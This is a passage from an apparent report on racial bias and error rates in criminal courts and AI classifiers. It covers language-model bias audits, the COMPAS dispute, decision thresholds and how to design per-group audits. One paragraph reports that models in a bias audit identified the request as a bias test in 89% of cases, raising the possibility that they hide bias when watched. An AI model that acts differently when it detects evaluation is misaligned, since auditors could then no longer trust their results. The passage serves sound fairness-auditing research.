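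Few defendants have got that far with statistics. A state committee reported in 2025 that it had found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on a statistical claim after a full hearing. The defence lost two of them because the judges rejected the expert's methods and wanted examples of people whom prosecutors had treated differently for similar conduct. A similar demand defeated McCleskey, and the California law was meant to avoid it. Defendants have had some success, as in *People v. Windom* in 2023, when a judge in Contra Costa County found that prosecutors had more often added the gang charges that carry life without parole when murder defendants were Black.

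### Drafting the evidence with a language model

Many public defenders can't afford experts. Komarla founded Redo.io, a nonprofit platform that holds about 95,000 California prison records. Lawyers use it to choose similar cases, and ordinary software calculates how sentences differ by race. A language model, GPT-5-mini, only writes the report explaining the results. Komarla didn't have the model do the calculations because general-purpose models had often miscalculated p-values in an earlier benchmark.

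Komarla tested the reports by generating 30 of them and having people with statistical training and GPT-5-mini score each one from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76 from the people and 0.71 from the model. The reports explained p-values well (0.84 from the people) but were poor at explaining what small or unbalanced samples meant for the result (about 0.6). This is a serious weakness with evidence of this kind. For example, one comparison of Black and white prisoners gave an odds ratio of 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.38, so the data could not show whether Black prisoners fared better or worse.

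The model had been instructed to attribute disparities to systemic factors rather than to inherent criminality, and the reports' average score for doing so was 1.00 after rounding, which shows that it followed the instruction. It is right never to attribute a disparity to inherent criminality, but a disparity may also come from differences between cases that are missing from the records, as a prosecutor would quickly point out. The records also leave out everyone the courts did not send to prison, which is another form of selective labels. A lawyer who gets a free report in an hour instead of a paid one in weeks could file many more claims, though judges who ask for individual examples will still reject some of them.

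### Faces and mock jurors

Powell had mentioned facial features as an example of how far McCleskey's argument might go. In *Looking Deathworthy* (2006), the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and three colleagues tested whether such features were linked to death sentences. They collected photographs of 44 Black men who had faced a penalty phase in Philadelphia for killing white people. Students who didn't know the men were defendants rated how stereotypically Black each one looked. After adjusting for the severity of the crime, the men's attractiveness and several other factors, the researchers found that juries had sentenced 57.5% of the more stereotypical-looking half to death and 24.4% of the other half. In 118 cases with Black victims, the two halves were sentenced to death at nearly the same rate, about 45%.

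As in the Georgia results, race mattered most when the victim was white. But with only 44 cases, the true gap could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from about 6 to 60 percentage points, and the result needs repeating with capital cases from other places. The researchers also didn't assign the faces to the cases, so an unrecorded difference between the crimes could account for some of the gap.

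A mock trial can hold the case constant and change only race. In a 2000 study, Mona Lynch and Craig Haney showed each jury-eligible participant one of four videos of the same penalty phase, which differed only in the race of the defendant and the victim. Participants treated Black defendants only slightly more harshly than white defendants, and most of the difference came from those who had understood the judge's instructions least. However, mock jurors know that nobody will die, and real juries talk for hours before they vote.

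Some lawyers now rehearse cases with simulated juries. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted common stereotypes and one who contradicted them. The simulated jurors generally judged defendants with backgrounds like their own more leniently than others. Experiments with human jurors have found the same tendency, though people sometimes judge members of their own group more harshly.

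In 15 of the 20 models, including the defendant's statement made the average verdict slightly harsher. Wu's results can't isolate the effect of race, because the defendants also differed in wealth, occupation and life story. They also provide little evidence about real juries, because GPT-5.4 generated both the cases and the jurors. They are mainly useful as a warning to lawyers who rehearse with these models.

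### Dialect and the death penalty

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers never mentioned race. Instead, they gave the models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, or in Standard American English. In one version of the experiment, they paired 2,019 African American English tweets with Standard American English translations, so the meaning stayed the same. In another, the two sets of tweets were unrelated. The published rates combine both versions, so part of the gap between dialects could come from what people tweeted about, although the researchers found broadly consistent results in the two.

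The models were given only a tweet and the fact that its writer had committed first-degree murder. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English. One small version of T5 instead chose death more often for speakers of Standard American English. In a second experiment, the only information about the case was that the person was accused of an unspecified crime. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English.

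The conviction experiment shows what this method misses. The gap between the dialects was 6.6 percentage points, but the models also convicted 62.1% of the Standard English speakers on no evidence except an unrelated tweet. An auditor who looked only at the gap would overlook this larger problem. The models had only two outcomes to choose from, so these rates don't predict how they would behave in a real case.

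When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were mostly positive, and models trained with human feedback gave only positive ones. That training had no clear effect on prejudice against the dialect, and larger models showed more of it. These models are all obsolete now, so their rates can't be applied to current systems, but the difference between naming a race and hinting at it appeared again in 2026.

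### Names and dialects in 2026

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, for racial bias, using names and dialect to signal race. When biographies were otherwise identical, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 percentage points on average. All 19 rated the writer of the African American English version of a text as less hireable, by about 30 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained the models to avoid the kind of bias that is easiest to check for, which is plausible but untested. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 short messages, so the size of the gap could change with other texts.

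In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three somewhat older models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, on traits such as intelligence and aggression. The bias was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated them separately. Training a model to give both versions the same scores reduced the bias on some traits, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

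Audits that change only a name have produced conflicting results. Some earlier ones found that models favoured minority applicants, and others that models penalised them. In Törnberg's tests, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Two audits from later in 2026 found almost no differences. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent more than 40,000 requests to five recent models about job applications, loans and emergency patients. They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual standard of significance that many would produce about two false alarms by chance. No difference remained significant after the correction. In the hiring task, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

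They also checked whether their method could have detected a bias. It recovered a large artificial disparity that they planted in the rankings, but it was unreliable for small ones. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study. The results for loans and emergency patients were too imprecise to rule it out.

An audit can sometimes miss a bias because the model can tell that it is an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models declared a tie every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test for bias in 89% of cases. But they also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a bias. Only a disguised version, in which the applications varied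 in quality, could reveal a difference. In that version, being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about twice the largest effect of any group's names, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure that position mattered more.

An earlier pilot, *AgentFairBench* (2026) by Morla and colleagues, tested AI agents that take actions instead of giving ratings. Only 4 of its 34 results remained significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran reused its applicant profiles, so the two studies are not fully independent. In the medical cases, experts agreed with the pilot's labels only 67% of the time, so it is hard to say which answers were right.

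Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models share doctors' well-documented tendency to give Black patients less pain treatment. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same patients with different names or stated races. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across all models, and the few that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients. The result is strong for pain ratings, where the data rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, their first study could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points, four times the gap in death sentences that Hofmann and colleagues found.

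Even an unbiased model will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a medical agent took a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs with an identical prompt. If replacing a patient's typically white name with a typically Black one changes 9% of decisions, the name may have had no effect. An auditor has to run each case several times with the same name to know how much variation to expect.

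None of these 2026 audits asked a model to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The later ones suggest that a name alone has little effect on many current models' decisions, but Törnberg's results are much less reassuring about dialect. A court or police force that removed names and photographs from its files before giving them to a model would still leave in the defendant's own words, which may reveal dialect.

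The models in the pain study also disagreed widely about how to treat the same patient. Depending on the configuration, the white male patient whom Young and Matthews used as their reference received the high opioid dose in from 6% to 93% of responses. Nearly all configurations treated Black and white patients alike, but they can't all have been right about the dose.

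## Which error rates can be equal, and where to set the threshold

A system that applies the same rule to every file, whatever the person's race, can still have different error rates for different groups, because the groups may have different base rates. Any three of the base rate, the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the false negative rate determine the fourth, so nobody can set all four independently.

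### How the four rates fit together

Suppose a court tries *N* people and a share *p* of them are guilty. The court convicts all the guilty people except those it misses, so the number of correct convictions is *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If 4% of convictions are wrong, there are 4 false convictions for every 96 correct ones. In general, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) false convictions for each correct one, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of innocent people convicted. Dividing by the number of innocent people on trial, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false positive rate:

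FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made this identity central to the debate about risk scores. In the invented example of 1,000 murder defendants, 900 were guilty, and juries convicted 768 of them along with 32 innocent people. The formula gives a false positive rate of 9 × 1/24 × 0.853, or 32%, which matches a direct count of 32 convictions among the 100 innocent defendants.

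If two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, the first term is 1 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. If the false discovery rate and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the second group's false positive rate must be two-thirds of the first group's. For a classifier that catches any guilty people, all three rates can be equal only if it never flags an innocent person. A perfect classifier meets that condition, and so can a very cautious one that misses many guilty people.

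### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will commit another crime, based on their records and a questionnaire. *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016 (Angwin, Larson and colleagues), reported that the software was biased against Black people. The reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating any score of 5 or more as a flag.

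| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who did (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Did not reoffend, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |

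ProPublica based its case on false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, a property called calibration.

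Both sides' figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why they are compatible. The two groups had base rates of 51% and 39% and nearly equal false discovery rates, so COMPAS could not have had both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

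The identity accounts for only part of the gap. If COMPAS had had the same false discovery and false negative rates for Black and white defendants, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%. The actual rate was 45% because the software also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. Base rates alone also can't show whether the software was fair, because average error rates can differ between groups even when borderline cases are held to the same standard, as with reversals on appeal.

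Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off too low. When its reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get one. Chouldechova also found the gap persisted among defendants with few previous offences. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

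*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the false discovery rate but hardly affects the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. The mistake therefore distorted the figures that Northpointe relied on more than it distorted ProPublica's headline finding.

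### Where the debate stands in 2026

The arithmetic is no longer seriously disputed, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends it. The paper compares three notions of fairness: both groups have the same distribution of scores, errors occur at the same rates for both, and a given score means the same thing for both. If base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of them. The paper also proves that when the groups' data differ, passing a finite list of fairness tests never guarantees passing every other test. Removing all information about group membership from the data doesn't solve the problem, because when base rates differ it also removes the information needed for prediction. Removing only some of it can keep some predictive power, but more fairness is lost as the gap in base rates grows.

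The remaining disagreement is about which rate should matter most and whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the treatment of base rates first among the statistical objections to ProPublica's analysis. But the base rate in these data measures new charges, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

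Suppose that half the people in each of two towns reoffend, and police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one town and 70% in the other. The recorded base rates are 45% and 35%, though the true rates are equal. Even a program that predicted reoffending perfectly would seem to make mistakes. It would flag 50 people in every 100, and its apparent false positive rate would be 5 out of 55 (9%) in the first town and 15 out of 65 (23%) in the second. An auditor would conclude that the program was unfair to the town with less effective police. A program that learned from the arrest records would wrongly rate people in the first town as more dangerous than people in the second.

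Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from their review of the research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. The scores are also only moderately accurate. One review of six pretrial tools found that they ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

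### From arrest to verdict

In murder trials, the base rate of guilt depends on whom police and prosecutors choose as defendants. Suppose juries try 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second are guilty. In both groups, the juries convict 95% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent.

In the first group, juries convict 855 guilty people and 20 innocent ones, so 2.3% of the convictions are wrong. In the second, they convict 760 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, so 5% are wrong. A convicted person from the second group is more than twice as likely to be innocent, even though juries are equally accurate for both groups, because arrests in the second group are less accurate.

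To bring the second group's figure down to 2.3%, juries would have to convict about 9% of its innocent defendants instead of 20%, while still convicting 95% of the guilty. They could do that only with better evidence, because demanding more proof from the same evidence would also lead them to acquit more of the guilty.

On the death-row lists, the recorded exoneration rate is about 1.7 times as high for Black prisoners as for white ones. Even if this gap is not a product of unequal discovery, biased juries may not be the cause. The same gap would appear if juries were equally accurate for both groups and the ratio of innocent to guilty defendants were about 1.7 times as high among the Black people on trial. An audit of verdicts alone could not distinguish these explanations.

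### The threshold rule

Equalising rates is one way to choose a threshold. Another is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that, on the evidence, a person is guilty with probability *P*. Convicting carries a 1 − *P* chance of a false positive, and acquitting carries a *P* chance of a miss. Convicting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false positive) is less than *P* × (cost of a miss), which rearranges to

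*P* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

In the *Seton Hall Law Review*, Koppl (2018) follows the philosopher Larry Laudan in giving a version of this rule for juries. The rule depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

| Cost of a false positive, compared with a miss | Flag only if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| One-fifteenth as bad | 0.06 |
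| Equally bad | 0.50 |
| 10 times as bad | 0.91 |
| 100 times as bad | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.999 |

The figure of ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1765 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer." People who build risk scores often weigh the errors the other way round. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies thresholds of 0.28 or lower. In an experiment on the COMPAS data, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one set of weights gave a best threshold of 0.15 and led to more detentions. A score designed with such weights is unsuitable for an irreversible decision.

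Blackstone's ratio, though, is about how many errors of each kind occur, while the rule is about how bad each kind is. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) disputes the common reading that he meant jurors should be 91% sure. Suppose a court convicts above 0.91, and that 900 of its defendants are 99% likely to be guilty and 100 are 50% likely. It will convict about 9 innocent people and acquit about 50 guilty ones, a ratio of between five and six to one. If only 20 defendants are in the doubtful group, the same threshold gives a ratio close to one to one. Lawyers generally read Blackstone loosely. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* says "The ratio itself is unimportant" and emphasizes the general preference for false acquittals over false convictions.

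#### If the cost has no limit

If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, as some people would say, the threshold becomes 1, and no amount of evidence is enough, because witnesses can lie and laboratories can mix up samples. A state that accepted this would have to stop executing people. If it also thought that taking decades of an innocent person's life was infinitely bad, it would have to stop imprisoning people too. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2018) warns that unbounded protections could interfere too much with convicting the guilty.

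The rule also fails when either kind of error can kill someone. If a targeting system misses an attacker who goes on to kill somebody, that loss is infinite too, so the ratio of the two losses is undefined and the rule gives no threshold.

Institutions accept a finite ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a miss, whether or not they name one. If 4.1% of people sentenced to death are innocent, their average probability of guilt is 95.9%, and the weakest cases must be below that. Acting on a case at 95.9% makes sense only if a false positive is at most about 23 times as bad as a miss. Jurors don't make this calculation, and many probably thought the weak cases were stronger than they were, so the figure describes what the system has tolerated rather than values anyone has stated. If about 10% of the people the Lavender system marked were not militants, as Israeli officers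 reportedly found, the same reasoning gives a ratio of at most nine to one.

### How much worse is a false conviction?

American law follows Blackstone's principle. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1895 to explain the presumption of innocence, and again in 1970 when it held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in state criminal trials. The usual defence of the principle is that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal.

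Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, calls that defence incomplete because it looks at one case at a time and ignores the effects on the whole system. He argues that the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might even leave them worse off. He also points out that it became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. That history weakens the case for applying a ten-to-one ratio to shoplifting, but not to murder trials in states with the death penalty.

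Laudan objects that false acquittals also have victims. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), he argued that we should compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of being victimised by someone falsely acquitted. In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent* (2015), he complained that more than two dozen studies had examined false convictions and virtually none had examined how often courts acquit the guilty. Findley (2018), who challenges Laudan in the *Seton Hall Law Review*, summarises his view as holding that criminal justice exists mainly to minimise harm from either kind of error.

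Laudan is right that the comparison needs both numbers. But a false conviction can also leave a criminal free, because police usually stop looking. In 112 of the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States, the tests identified the real culprit. In the McCollum and Brown case, the man whom DNA later implicated killed someone else after the two had confessed. When someone else committed the crime, convicting an innocent person therefore does much of the damage of a false acquittal, in addition to the harm to the person convicted.

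His argument has much less force at the penalty phase of a capital trial. By then the jury has convicted the defendant, and a mistaken life sentence does not free a murderer. A "miss" then loses only the benefits of execution beyond those of life imprisonment, such as retribution or any extra deterrence. Someone who accepts ten to one for the verdict should therefore want a higher threshold for execution, unless they value those extra benefits very highly.

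#### What the public thinks

Most Americans don't share Blackstone's preference when researchers let them say that the errors are equally bad. Garrett and Mitchell report in *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) that 61% of more than 12,000 people thought the two errors equally harmful to society, 25% thought false convictions were worse, and 14% thought false acquittals were worse. Earlier surveys made people choose between the errors, and about three-quarters of those who chose said convicting the innocent was worse.

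"Equally bad", taken literally, means a threshold of 50%, or convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Most of the 61% probably would not do that. When the researchers asked people to divide 100 wrong verdicts between the two kinds, the most common answer was fifty-fifty, but the average was 39 false convictions to 61 false acquittals. People were also willing to pay an average of about $69 more in extra tax each year to prevent false convictions than to prevent false acquittals. A murder question produced the same pattern, but it described a sentence of life in prison, so the survey does not show what people think about executing the innocent.

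Opinions about which error is worse affect verdicts. In one mock-jury study, participants most worried about false acquittals convicted 58% of the time, while those most worried about false convictions convicted 25% of the time on the same evidence. So the threshold for conviction depends on who is on the jury. Software at least applies the same threshold to everyone, and an outsider can ask who chose it and why.

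### What irreversibility adds

An error that nobody can undo is worse than the same error with a chance of correction. Suppose a wrongful conviction does 100 units of harm if it is permanent and 40 if the authorities correct it after some years. They seem to find about 38% of the errors on death row, so the expected harm is 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 40, or about 77. Immediate execution removes the chance of correction and raises the expected harm to 100. If a miss does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.91.

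That is a small increase, and the example suggests two conclusions. A punishment that is reversible in law but that nobody ever reviews costs almost as much as an irreversible one. And if irreversibility changes the threshold only slightly, raising the threshold is not an adequate response to it. (The example treats an execution as no worse than dying in prison, and anyone who disagrees should increase the 100.)

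The threshold rule assumes that someone must decide now, so it leaves out the value of waiting. Exonerations can come decades after the sentence, and a state that executes prisoners sooner gives up those corrections. It also loses information about its errors, because mistakes that are never officially corrected go uncounted, and a wrong threshold can stay in place for decades.

### Three remedies and their costs

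The most direct remedy for unequal error rates is a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a higher cut-off for Black defendants in Broward County had given them the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants. COMPAS would have wrongly flagged about 421 of them instead of 805, and missed about 907 reoffenders instead of 532. That is roughly one extra miss for each false alarm avoided, which is easily acceptable under Blackstone's ratio but not if a miss is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The gap in false discovery rates would also widen, to about 30% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, so white defendants could then complain that their high scores were less reliable.

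A county that insisted on equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags would have to accept many more misses. Chouldechova calculates that the software would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Since most victims of violent crime are of the same race as the offender, much of the harm would fall on Black victims. Separate thresholds also treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American courts would probably see as discrimination.

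A single higher threshold avoids that objection and protects innocent people in every group, but it can make the comparison between groups look worse. Suppose it lowers the false positive rate from 20% to 3% in one group and from 10% to 1% in the other. The ratio between the groups rises from two to three, although far fewer innocent people are harmed in both. ProPublica also found a higher ratio at the higher COMPAS cut-off. When the harm is irreversible, the number of people harmed should count for more than the ratio. A higher threshold also misses more cases, and an organisation that loses leads may soon lower it again, as the UK police did with their face-search software.

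The third remedy is to send doubtful cases for further review. Suppose the loss is 10 units for a false positive, 1 for a miss and 0.2 for a thorough review that always finds the truth. If *P* is the probability that flagging a person is correct, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *P*) from flagging them and *P* from releasing them. To keep the expected loss lowest, the system should flag people when *P* is above 98%, release them when it is below 20% and review everyone in between. Without review, it would flag everyone above 91%.

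Real reviews are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when judges improve a decision by overriding a risk score, and some Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target. A review that only confirms the machine's answer adds work without removing errors. Reviews also take time, and if one group's cases more often rest on weak evidence, its members will spend longer in custody or under suspicion while they wait.

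In capital cases, a life sentence can serve as this kind of postponement because it leaves time for new evidence to appear. But exonerations become much rarer once prisoners leave death row. Unless the state keeps paying for lawyers and investigators after it removes the threat of execution, an innocent prisoner will probably still die in prison.

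## Designing a per-group audit when a false positive cannot be undone

Researchers studying the mistakes of American criminal courts have had to work with exoneration lists, appeal records and the cloth clippings that one serologist happened to keep, because the courts were not designed to let outsiders count those mistakes. An organisation deploying a classifier can do better by deciding before the first case what to record, whom to check and how to respond if the checks reveal a problem.

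### Decisions to make before collecting data

Auditors should write down the one decision they are auditing and the harm it can do. "Face recognition" is too vague a description. In a police search, the software returns a face, an officer decides to pursue that person and a judge signs a warrant. The arrest is the harm that nobody can reverse, so auditors should measure how often a search leads to an arrest based on a wrong match, as well as how often it returns the wrong face. If the two rates are close, the officers' checks are catching very little.

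Auditors next have to choose an error rate. Anyone who acts on flags needs the false discovery rate, while the false positive rate is more useful for judging a camera that scans everyone in a station. Groups with different base rates will usually differ on at least one of the two, so auditors have to say in advance which rate will decide the audit's outcome. They should also report the number of people harmed, since a false positive rate of 0.1% among a million passers-by means 1,000 people wrongly flagged.

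Auditors also have to choose the groups in advance, because if they divide people in enough ways, some group will look badly treated by chance. The list should include combinations such as race with sex, as the results for Black women in the UK police test showed. But four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands already make 24 groups, each of which needs its own sample.

Ground truth has to come from something the classifier did not influence. A conviction is poor evidence that a face match was right if the match led to the arrest and the arrest led to a guilty plea. The photo line-up in Robert Williams's case has the same flaw. Fingerprints, DNA, phone records and confirmed alibis are better evidence. Reviewers should not know whether the software flagged a case, and at least two should judge each case separately, as the researchers did with Virginia's DNA exclusions.

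Finally, the organisation should write down what it will do about each possible result and who has the power to do it. Otherwise complaints can lead it to abandon a remedy, as they led UK police chiefs to drop their higher threshold for face searches. *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* (Bryant, 2026) sets out principles from the Vera Institute of Justice, a US research and advocacy organisation. They include naming a person or body that is accountable for each system and regularly checks it for error and bias. That person or body also needs the authority to switch the system off.

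### Sampling people the system did not flag

A random sample of flagged people is enough to estimate the false discovery rate. The false positive rate also requires a sample of the people whom the system left alone. If *F* people were flagged and a share *w* of them wrongly, and *U* people were not flagged and a share *i* of them rightly, then

false positive rate = (*w* × *F*) / (*w* × *F* + *i* × *U*)

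When the base rate is low, *i* is close to 1, so auditors need to check only a small sample of unflagged people. In a murder court, where most defendants are guilty, they would have to check many more acquittals.

Auditors can check a larger share of flagged cases than of other cases, as long as they correct for it afterwards. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI, used this approach. A model had sorted passages from company filings, and in the main round the researchers checked 250 of the 2,929 it had flagged, 200 of 447 borderline ones and 350 of the 22,703 that no version of the model had flagged. They recorded each passage's chance of selection and weighted the passage by the inverse of that chance. On average, a checked passage from the unflagged group represented about 65 passages, and a borderline one represented about two. An audit of decisions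 about people can use the same design, with most of the checking where mistakes are likely and some everywhere else.

### How many people to check

To compare two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 4% and 2%, the bracketed part is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004. Dividing gives 145, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,140.

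| Error rates to tell apart | People to check in each group | Errors to expect in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 | 47 and 23 |

The last column hardly changes because detecting a doubled error rate takes about 70 errors in all, however rare errors are. When errors are rarer, auditors must check more people to find that many.

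The death-row lists contain about 200 errors from half a century, but those cases aren't a random sample. If auditors could establish the truth about 1,140 Black and 1,140 white prisoners chosen at random, they would have a good chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 2% one. That sample would be only a quarter of all death sentences since 1972. But the truth is hard to establish. In Virginia, DNA testing produced a usable result in only 8% of killings without a sexual assault, and at that rate auditors would need about 14,500 convictions in each group.

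#### When the audit finds no errors

A result of zero errors also needs to come with its sample size. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero errors in 300 checks is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

Published audits often include groups far smaller than that. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared error rates for any group with at least 30 records of each true status, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) kept groups with as few as 25. Those minimums may be reasonable for comparing methods, but a group with no errors in 25 checks could still have a true error rate of 12%. Counting records can also overstate the sample size. In one hospital data set in *Same Model, Different People*, the 43 readmissions in one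 group came from only 38 patients, and the 31 in another came from only 24. Similarly, if the software confuses a face with the same lookalike ten times, those are not ten independent checks.

#### Mistakes by the reviewers

Reviewers make errors too, and these matter more as the classifier gets better. If *a* is the share of correct flags that reviewers wrongly reject and *b* is the share of wrong flags that they miss, then

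true rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the true false discovery rate is 0.4% and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct flags, they will report a rate of about 1.4%, and most of the errors they report will be their own mistakes rather than the classifier's. Auditors can estimate the reviewers' error rates by mixing in cases whose answers they already know.

### Testing against a stated tolerance

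Two groups never have exactly the same error rate, and a large enough sample will make even a trivial gap statistically significant. A small sample has the opposite problem and can miss a gap that matters. Auditors can deal with both by stating the largest gap they will accept, called the tolerance, and then calculating a range for the true gap. The standard error of the gap is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

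and the limits lie a chosen number of standard errors either side of the measured gap. If the lower limit is above the tolerance, the auditors can certify a violation. If the upper limit is below it, they can certify that the gap is acceptable. Otherwise the audit is undecided.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) refines the test for violations and applies it to the COMPAS risk scores. High scores were right 3.8 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the lower limit of that gap was 2.51 points at 90% confidence. With that lower limit, the gap is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3, so the verdict depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose and defend.

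The 2.51 figure seems too high, because Tang and colleagues treated the white defendants' rate as exact. Their method allows that only if the error in the reference rate is negligible, but ProPublica's data include just 854 white defendants with high scores. Including that uncertainty in the ordinary formula gives a lower limit of about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. The violation of a 1-point tolerance therefore holds at 90% confidence but not at 95%.

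Showing that the gap between two groups' error rates exceeds a tolerance takes more data than showing that a gap exists. The denominator in the sample-size formula becomes the squared distance between the true gap and the tolerance, instead of the squared gap. If the true rates are 4% and 2% and the tolerance is 1 point, that distance is 1 point instead of 2, and the number of people needed in each group rises from 1,140 to about 4,550.

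#### Ratios and differences

A tolerance can be a ratio ("no more than twice as high") or a difference in percentage points. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that a stricter threshold can shrink the difference while raising the ratio. It models a system that raises an alert when enough of a person's attributes match, and applies the model to census data. With an alert at three matches, the false alert rate was 69.6% for Asian and Pacific Islander men and 16.9% for Black women, a ratio of about 4. At seven matches, the rates fell to 7.7% and 0.1%, and the ratio rose to 107. When harm is irreversible, it is safer to limit each group's own rate and set the tolerance in percentage points, using the ratio as extra information.

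#### Who has to prove what

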